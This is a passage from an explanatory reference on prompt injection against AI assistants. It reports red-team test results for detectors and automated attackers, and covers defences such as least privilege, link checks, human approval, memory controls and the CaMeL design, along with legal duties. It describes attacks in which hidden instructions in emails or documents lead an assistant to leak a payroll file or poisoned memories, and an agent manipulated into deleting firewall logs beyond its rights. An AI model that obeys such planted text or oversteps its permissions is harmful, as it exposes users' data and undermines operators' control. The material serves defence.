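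| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

For browsers, "detectors on" means auto mode. In the other settings it means the probes alone.

The coding and screen tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. Shade had already practised on the test scenarios, an advantage no real attacker would have. Someone who attacks a real company 200 times also risks being noticed. Anthropic therefore treats the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks.

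Against that attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they fully protected only two of the 40 scenarios. Detectors help a lot against someone who sends a single hostile file, but much less against someone who can keep trying.

The probes also helped some models far more than others. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 91% to 18% against Claude Opus 5, but only from 19% to 16% against Claude Sonnet 5. The most likely explanation is that most of the attacks that could get past Sonnet 5 could also get past the probes. A second layer of defense helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. Anthropic is right that an attack would have to defeat both the probes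 and the action detector, but the same disguise might work on both.

### A safeguard that made things worse

In the coding tests, a detector meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking weakened the defence against prompt injection. When the detector flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Judging by the figures, attacks succeeded in almost nine out of ten of the requests it handled.

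No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the detector had already sent the requests that looked most like hacking to an older model, and those could well have included the most effective attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its detectors affect each other. Switching to an older model did no measurable harm in Gray Swan's test with a fixed list of attacks, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the problem.

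### Zero successes in the browser

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest in July 2026 that the model might have solved prompt injection for browsers. Two months later, Anthropic reported a browser test with 110 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of them with the detectors off and in none with auto mode on.

Although no attack succeeded in the 110 scenarios, attacks could still work in up to 2.7% of similar situations, at 95% confidence, if the scenarios are a fair sample. The sample also somewhat favours the newer models, because the attacks were originally written for Claude Opus 4.7. However, the test with the detectors off is harsher than real use, because Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always has them on.

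Earlier results for models operating a screen were much worse. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's September test, so they probably count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios. That is a large improvement in seven months, unless the attacker became weaker in between.

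Coding results, by contrast, got worse. In February, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards. By September, Claude models did worse in coding than in any other setting. But Gray Swan had built a better attacker, so the newer models were not necessarily easier to fool.

### The newest models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the results for Fable 5.1 are one version behind. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newer model's system card has a section on prompt injection.

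Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports jailbreak results for the latest models from OpenAI and Google. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded on the first try 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rate against Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. These rates don't show how well either model would resist malicious instructions planted in an email, because a model can be good at refusing dangerous requests from its user but bad at noticing instructions from someone else.

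PromptArmor says its test is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, Carbon resisted the attacks in every other reported test, which is a good record, although companies don't publish all their tests.

### False alarms

Anthropic does not report the probes' false alarm rate with these results. That rate largely determines whether a detector is usable, since one that flagged every page would stop every attack but make the assistant useless.

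Suppose a detector catches 99% of the web pages that contain manipulation and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. Khodayari and colleagues found manipulation on about 8 pages per million. In a million pages, the detector would catch about 8 pages with manipulation (0.99 × 8) and wrongly flag about 10,000 without it (0.01 × 999,992). Only about one alarm in 1,260 would be correct, even though the detector classifies 99% of pages correctly.

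In general, if a share p of pages is bad, the detector catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the proportion of alarms that are correct is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. A detector that caught every bad page would still raise the same 10,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one good page in 126,000.

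The effect of false alarms on users depends on how the assistant responds to them. An assistant that reads 20 pages to answer a question has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If it asked for permission each time, people would learn to click "continue" without reading, and would probably do the same on the rare occasion when the alarm was real. If it skipped flagged pages instead, it would lose only 1% of the pages, which is tolerable for someone looking for a restaurant. But a security researcher might lose most of the pages that mattered, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as the attacks.

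A larger share of alarms are correct when a mailbox is under attack, because hostile messages make up much more of the total. Suppose the building firm where Maria keeps the accounts receives 20 hostile messages and 980 ordinary ones in a week. The same detector would catch about 20 hostile messages and raise about 10 false alarms, so two alarms in three would be correct. Its alarms are right more often than wrong whenever more than 1% of messages are hostile.

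In a week without an attack, the firm would still get about ten false alarms, and Maria couldn't easily tell whether an attack had occurred. Ignoring the alarms could be expensive, but so could losing a customer's order because the detector had hidden it.

Missed attacks are also a bigger problem in her mailbox than on the web. Even if the detector has a 99% chance of catching each message, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 gets through, and one may be enough to lose the payroll file. The real chance could be higher, because a figure such as 99% is measured on a particular set of attacks and may not hold for an attacker who has adapted to the detector.

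Developers have to choose between these errors. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for its hacking detector and accepts that the detector will block some harmless work. That seems reasonable when a missed attack could help someone damage critical infrastructure. A detector that interrupted every tenth newsletter summary would be much harder to justify, and users would look for a way to turn it off.

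### Whether a complete fix is possible

In a December 2025 statement on AI browser security, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which trick people into giving away secrets or access. The comparison implies that the realistic goal is to limit the damage, as it is with fraud. The NCSC also expects some attacks to succeed regardless of the training and detectors a developer adds.

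Anthropic's browser results are the best argument for more optimism. Attacks that almost never succeed may matter little in practice to a person who uses an assistant to compare hotel prices, but a bank with a million customers could reasonably decide that even a 0.1% success rate was too high.

*ASIDE* changes a model's architecture by rotating the list of numbers that internally represents each data token. The software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so an attacker who controls only the text can't undo it, even if the text sounds like an order from the operator. In the researchers' tests, this made models more resistant to prompt injection even without special safety training, but the models were open ones much smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

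The main doubt about ASIDE is whether labelling the source of text more clearly is enough. To resist an attack, a model has to recognise that a sentence came from a web page and also refrain from acting on it. ASIDE makes the source much harder to mistake, but the model must still learn what to do with that information. Parameterised queries protect a database without relying on learning, and a model architecture would need an equally strict mechanism to count as a fix.

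A model that could never act on instructions in a document, such as Willison's forwarded questionnaire, would be safer but less useful. A model that could act on them with the user's permission would need a reliable way to tell how much the user had permitted. This is fairly clear from a request like "Answer the questions in this form" but not from "Deal with this email", and people will keep making vague requests because much of an assistant's appeal is that they don't have to be specific.

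OpenAI's pessimism is the better assumption for products on sale now, and Anthropic's own figures support it. With the probes on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against any other Claude model, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. A new architecture would have to resist an attacker who knows how it works and gets just as many tries.

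## How organisations limit the damage

Organisations can also assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. OWASP considers this the most effective approach to prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine. With these restrictions, the surrounding software blocks an email assistant from sending out the payroll file even if the assistant follows instructions in a hostile email.

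Microsoft (2025) calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. Training, marking and detectors are probabilistic because they only make attacks less likely to succeed. Deterministic defences give stronger protection, but only against specific attacks. A mail program that never loads images from unknown servers prevents data from leaking through such images, but it doesn't stop the model from misreporting a contract.

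OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so its payment system limits how much the worker can refund. The limit works equally well when a model issues the refunds.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the data and powers its task needs. It is central to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand wrote together.

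The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a patch and also to tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider has no right to delete them. If the agent could write only to the folders that patches need, the deletion would fail, however persuasive the request.

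Permissions also need upkeep. The agencies recommend passwords and keys that expire when a job ends, a fresh check of each request, and a list of approved tools that specifies their versions. Such a list would help with the connectors that gained new capabilities after companies had approved them. However, somebody has to review every new version, and the agent may lose access to a useful tool during the review.

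David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If Maria's assistant opened an email from a stranger, it would lose access to the payroll records, because the stranger has no access to them.

The assistant could still summarise the email, but it couldn't compare an invoice with the firm's own orders, the kind of task that makes an assistant useful. The Record reports that the person who made the proposal acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

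Microsoft offers a milder restriction that lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Copilot keeps most of its usefulness, but somebody has to label the files correctly, and the restriction does not cover a payroll file that nobody labelled.

A system prompt cannot replace such restrictions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's advice that these hidden instructions should never be the only control on who may do what.

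### Blocking the ways out

After the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route. It then looked for variants and blocked some untrusted links.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites isn't enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors to another one, and an attacker can exploit that. A strict list also produces many warnings about harmless sites.

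ChatGPT therefore checks the exact address. A separate program collects addresses from the public web and has no access to anyone's conversations. If the address the model requests is in this collection, ChatGPT opens it automatically. An address with Maria's salary attached would not be there, since nobody had published it. ChatGPT then tries another site or shows her a warning. Users occasionally get a warning about a harmless page that is too new or too personal to be in the collection, such as a private booking link.

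OpenAI states that this protects only against leaks through the address itself. A page in the collection can still be full of false information.

Google's Chrome browser also restricts which websites an agent can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component that decides which websites are relevant to a task without reading their content. The design has one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent buying ingredients could read a recipe site and fill a basket at a shop, but it couldn't open the user's bank account.

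As of December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version, with a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker expected to adjust the limits after seeing how they interfered with real tasks. A strict list blocks more thefts, but it also stops the agent when an unlisted site has the best price.

OpenAI offers a stricter, optional setting for people who face greater risks, presumably including executives with valuable secrets (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). The setting limits outgoing network requests "at the expense of disabling or limiting some useful features", according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. OpenAI also puts warning labels on some other features that use the network, and acknowledges in *Elevated Risk labels* that the industry has not yet fully addressed their risks.

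Even a well-guarded agent may leak a little information. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can see whether an agent used a tool, the agent can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question by using it or not. Stealing a customer list this way would be very slow, but one answer might be enough to learn whether a firm is bidding for a contract.

### Human approval

Some actions are useful but too dangerous for a model to take on its own. The six agencies want a person to approve actions that could do serious damage or be hard to undo, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want the designer or operator to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a manipulated prompt could cause it to skip approval.

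In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Chrome's agent must ask before it opens certain sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, or signs in with a saved password. The site check uses a fixed list, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The agent is also designed to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message, though it will only "try to pause" before a payment.

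Each approval request interrupts the user, and OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without checking, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose Maria's assistant asks for approval 30 times a day, and one request in 6,000 results from manipulation. She would see a manipulated request about once in 200 working days. Having approved thousands of legitimate requests by then, she would probably approve that one too.

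It helps to ask users for approval less often and to ask better questions. The agencies suggest sorting actions by their likely damage and how easily someone can reverse them. Moving an email to another folder needs no approval, but paying a new supplier does. Each question should also show what is at stake. When ChatGPT detects that it is about to pass on information from the conversation, it can show the user that information before asking.

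Anthropic lets users give up some of this protection to work faster, through "Act without asking" in its Chrome extension and auto mode in Claude Code. Auto mode's detectors reduce the risk of approval fatigue, but they can miss an attack that a careful person would catch.

User approval offers little protection when the user has been deceived along with the assistant. If a false summary has led Maria to believe that a supplier changed its bank account, a request to pay the new account will look normal to her. She would need to ring the supplier on a number she already had, which takes a few minutes and works even if the assistant is completely wrong.

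### Controls on persistent memory

Memory allows a delay between an attacker's manipulation of an AI assistant and the resulting harm. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions. Nothing happens at first, but days later, in an unrelated conversation, the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule.

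Human approval is harder to arrange for memories because assistants often save them in the background. By the time a memory causes harm, the user may have forgotten the document it came from, and an investigator has to connect the harm to something the assistant read days earlier.

Microsoft 365 Copilot checks content for malicious instructions before saving it to memory. When the model generates an explicit request to save something, another check compares that request with what the user wanted. Organisations can control the memory feature for all staff, and their security teams can see in the logs when a memory changed. Individual users can view their saved memories, delete them or switch the feature off.

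Switching off the assistant's memory is the surest protection, but the user then has to repeat their preferences in every conversation. Reviewing the list of saved memories is less drastic but also less reliable, because a note that the user prefers a particular timber merchant looks the same whether the user said so or a marketing button planted it.

Microsoft's design principles include recording where each memory came from and checking it again before the assistant uses it. The company says it is moving towards these principles. Its logs already show that a memory changed, but tracing a memory from the original document to a later answer is still a goal.

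### Logs and changes to the system prompt

Organisations can use logs to detect an attack early and find what needs repairing, though logs don't stop the attack itself. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of one. He suggests recording enough to notice this, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs.

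The six agencies warn that agents' logs are long, repetitive and hard to search for anything meaningful. A full log of Maria's assistant would also contain a second copy of her private mail, which the firm would have to protect. Logs can mislead too, because if an attacker manipulates a trusted agent, the log shows a trusted agent doing things it was allowed to do. The agencies recommend that agents be unable to alter their own logs, and that a person review any request to delete a log.

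Operators also need to know when their own instructions change. Grok's July 2025 failure showed that operators have to review the final instructions the model receives, not just the file employees normally edit.

The agencies recommend cryptographic checks on an agent's task definitions. A program can compute a short fingerprint of the approved instructions and compare it with a fingerprint of the instructions about to reach the model. If a single character differs, the fingerprints won't match, and the program can abort startup. This check would probably have caught the old lines that returned to Grok's prompt in July, if xAI had run it after assembling the prompt. Operators should also keep earlier versions of the instructions so they can restore one that worked.

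Reviewing and testing a change delays it, even when it is an urgent repair. Two reviewers and a test run might take an hour, and a faulty bot would keep posting in the meantime. An operator can reduce the harm by switching the bot off first. Review does not protect users when the operator deliberately approves a misleading instruction.

A new model needs the same scrutiny as a new prompt. The UK government's *AI Insights* (2026) warns that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or vendor to another. After a model upgrade, a system may behave differently even if the operator leaves every instruction unchanged.

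### Checks on false information

Limits on tools do little to prevent false answers. OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, up-to-date sources and checking claims before anyone acts on them. The six agencies add that an agent should show where the important parts of its answer came from, and that operators should confirm critical points against more than one source.

A hospital could restrict its assistant to answering questions about drugs only from the hospital's own approved guidelines. An attacker would find it harder to plant text there than on the open web. But the assistant couldn't answer questions that the guidelines don't cover, and someone would have to keep the guidelines current. The model can also misstate what a good source says, so a citation is useful only if somebody checks the source.

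The agencies also suggest having several agents check each other. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. In the oncology experiment, having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answers helped only one of the four models.

Expert review is the stronger check. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for health systems. In its example, an assistant drafts a patient's discharge instructions and prepares medication changes, but a clinician must approve them before the medication list changes or a referral goes out. Software would first confirm the user's identity, screen the input, and check that the assistant is permitted to take the requested action.

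Academics at Monash University have proposed dividing responsibility for a hospital's AI assistant among several groups. Developers would build the technical controls, and hospital IT staff would monitor access. A clinical committee would decide what the assistant may be used for, and clinicians would answer for the individual decisions they approve. The academics acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing in practice.

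The main drawback of checking is the time it takes clinicians. If a hospital discharges 200 patients a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks take ten hours a day. A hospital that bought the assistant to save time will be tempted to shorten them. The clinician also has to look at the patient's record, because a manipulated draft may match a manipulated summary of that record.

### How CaMeL works

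Unlike the measures so far, which put limits around an assistant, CaMeL changes how the assistant itself works. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, and David C calls their paper one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. An alternative to training and marking is worth having because, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes, attackers who adapt have bypassed twelve recent defences, including spotlighting.

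CaMeL uses two models and ordinary software that runs programs. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to email the site manager the delivery date from the timber supplier's latest message.

1. The first model, the planner, sees Maria's request and a description of the available tools. It never sees her mail. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, extracts a delivery date, looks up the site manager in Maria's contacts and sends the date to that address.
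2. The ordinary software runs this program line by line. When it needs the date, it gives the message to the second model. That model can read untrusted text but can't use any tools, and it must return its answer in the form the program asked for, in this case a date.
3. The software attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software compares the labels with a set of rules. If sending the email would break a rule, it blocks the action or asks Maria.

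Suppose the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to send out the payroll file. The second model may be completely fooled, but it cannot open the file. The planner wrote the program before anyone read the message, and no step in it involves payroll, so the attacker can at most supply a wrong date.

Separating the models doesn't stop every attack. If Maria asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in the supplier's latest message, an attacker can change the address without changing the program. The program still runs as planned but sends the contract to a stranger. CaMeL uses labels to guard against this. The address carries a label showing that it came from an email, and a rule can require Maria's approval before the assistant sends a contract to such an address.

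Labels also have to survive when the software combines values. If it makes a new value *v* from *a* and *b*, the labels follow two rules:

sources(*v*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*v*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

When two values are combined, the new value has all the sources of both, and only people who may read both originals may read it. If anyone may see the delivery date but only Maria and the firm's owner may see the salaries, a message that contains both can go only to Maria and the owner. An attacker can't get around this by having the assistant paste a salary into a harmless note, because the note inherits the salary's restriction.

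### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

CaMeL's protection can make it much less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rule checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The two models stay separate whether or not the checks are on, so the loss comes from the rules alone. It is probably large in banking because so many ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, use an amount or account number from a document that someone else wrote, and the rules have to treat such values as suspect.

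A real product could rescue some of the blocked tasks by asking the user, but that brings back approval fatigue.

Protection may not have to make an agent less useful. Garby and Gordon built an agent that tracks labels in a similar way and never switches its protection off. On the same banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without its checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also produced a computer-checked proof that untrusted input can't influence the protected parts of a program in their system. The two successful attacks don't contradict the proof if they caused harm in a way it doesn't cover. Banking is only one of AgentDojo's four settings, so the result may not hold for messier tasks.

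The plan and the labels don't ensure that a summary is accurate. If Maria asks what a supplier's email says, the second model reads the email and writes the answer. Hostile text in the email can make the model leave out a fraud warning, and the software will still deliver the false summary as planned. The labels could at least show Maria that the summary is based on an outsider's email, but not which sentence is wrong.

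CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so a button that opens the assistant with a prefilled message, like those Microsoft found, passes the attacker's words to the planner. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that allows contracts to be sent to any address in the contact list offers no protection if the attacker is on that list.

A fixed plan works poorly for some jobs, such as comparing hotels, because the agent can't know which buttons a booking site will have until it reads the page. This may be why Google's Chrome browser uses only part of this approach. Its planner does read web pages, so an attacker can still mislead it. A second model, the "User Alignment Critic", then checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw page content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly.

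If the critic rejects an action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. This design is more flexible than CaMeL but offers a weaker guarantee, because the critic is also a model and can make mistakes. The critic also has less information than the planner, so it may approve a purchase from a dishonest shop if the purchase matches the user's goal. Parker says Google measures attack success rates to test its changes but doesn't publish them. Google offers outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these boundaries.

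Microsoft has developed a similar system called FIDES, which also controls where data may flow, though it presents FIDES as research, not as a Copilot feature. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists the drawbacks of such layers of defence for developers, including more complicated software, slower answers and blocked legitimate work.

### Official guidance

The six agencies give stricter advice than most companies that sell assistants. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Giving an assistant access to a firm's payroll would go against this advice, as would connecting many of the products described in this reference to a company's mail and files in the usual way.

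The agencies' advice is cautious but easier to justify than a blanket ban. They recommend starting agents on small, clearly defined tasks and giving them more powers only as experience supports it. They also note that a simpler tool, or dropping a pointless process, may be safer than using an agent.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. These decisions take little effort and would let staff know whom to call in an emergency, even outside working hours. The NCSC also says that an organisation should not deploy an agent yet if it can't follow what the agent is doing or can't contain it.

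Six organisations, including CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, wrote the joint guidance, which refers readers to NIST for the underlying security model, zero trust. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside the organisation. It therefore checks an agent's request to open a file even if it let the agent open the same file yesterday. NIST also publishes a framework for managing AI risks, which private companies may adopt voluntarily.

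### What the law requires

None of this guidance is binding on a private company by itself, although a contract or a regulator can make parts of it matter. The legal duties come from elsewhere:

| Rule | Binding on private companies | Who has to act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance on agents | No | Anyone who builds or runs an agent | Published in May 2026 |
| NIST's frameworks | No | Companies that choose to adopt them | Already available |
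| EU AI Act, cybersecurity duty | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty | Yes | Manufacturers of digital products | Since September 2026 |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Organisations that use personal data, and their suppliers | Since 2018 |

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to a degree that suits their purpose. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or outputs by exploiting weaknesses. That description fits prompt injection well, although the article doesn't mention it.

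The duty covers only uses that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include ranking job applicants, so the provider of such a system would have to address hidden text in CVs. Maria's email assistant probably isn't high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the duty to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Other laws may still apply in the meantime.

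Data protection law already applies to leaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If Maria's firm is in the EU and its assistant sends out the payroll file, the firm is normally the controller, even though it didn't build the assistant. The firm must report the leak to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the employees is high, the firm must also tell them.

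The vendor usually counts as a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. A processor has its own duty to keep the data secure and must tell the controller promptly about a leak. Employees can claim compensation from either company, but the vendor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the firm's lawful instructions. The vendor would more likely be liable for a flaw like EchoLeak, which customers could neither see nor repair, while the firm would more likely be liable if it had connected the assistant to every file for convenience.

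A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that an organisation broke the GDPR, which requires appropriate rather than perfect security. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak caused by outsiders isn't enough to prove that a controller's protections were inadequate, but that the controller has to show they were adequate. A firm that gave its assistant access to payroll without needing to would find that difficult, because agencies of five governments and several companies that sell assistants have warned that such systems can be fooled.
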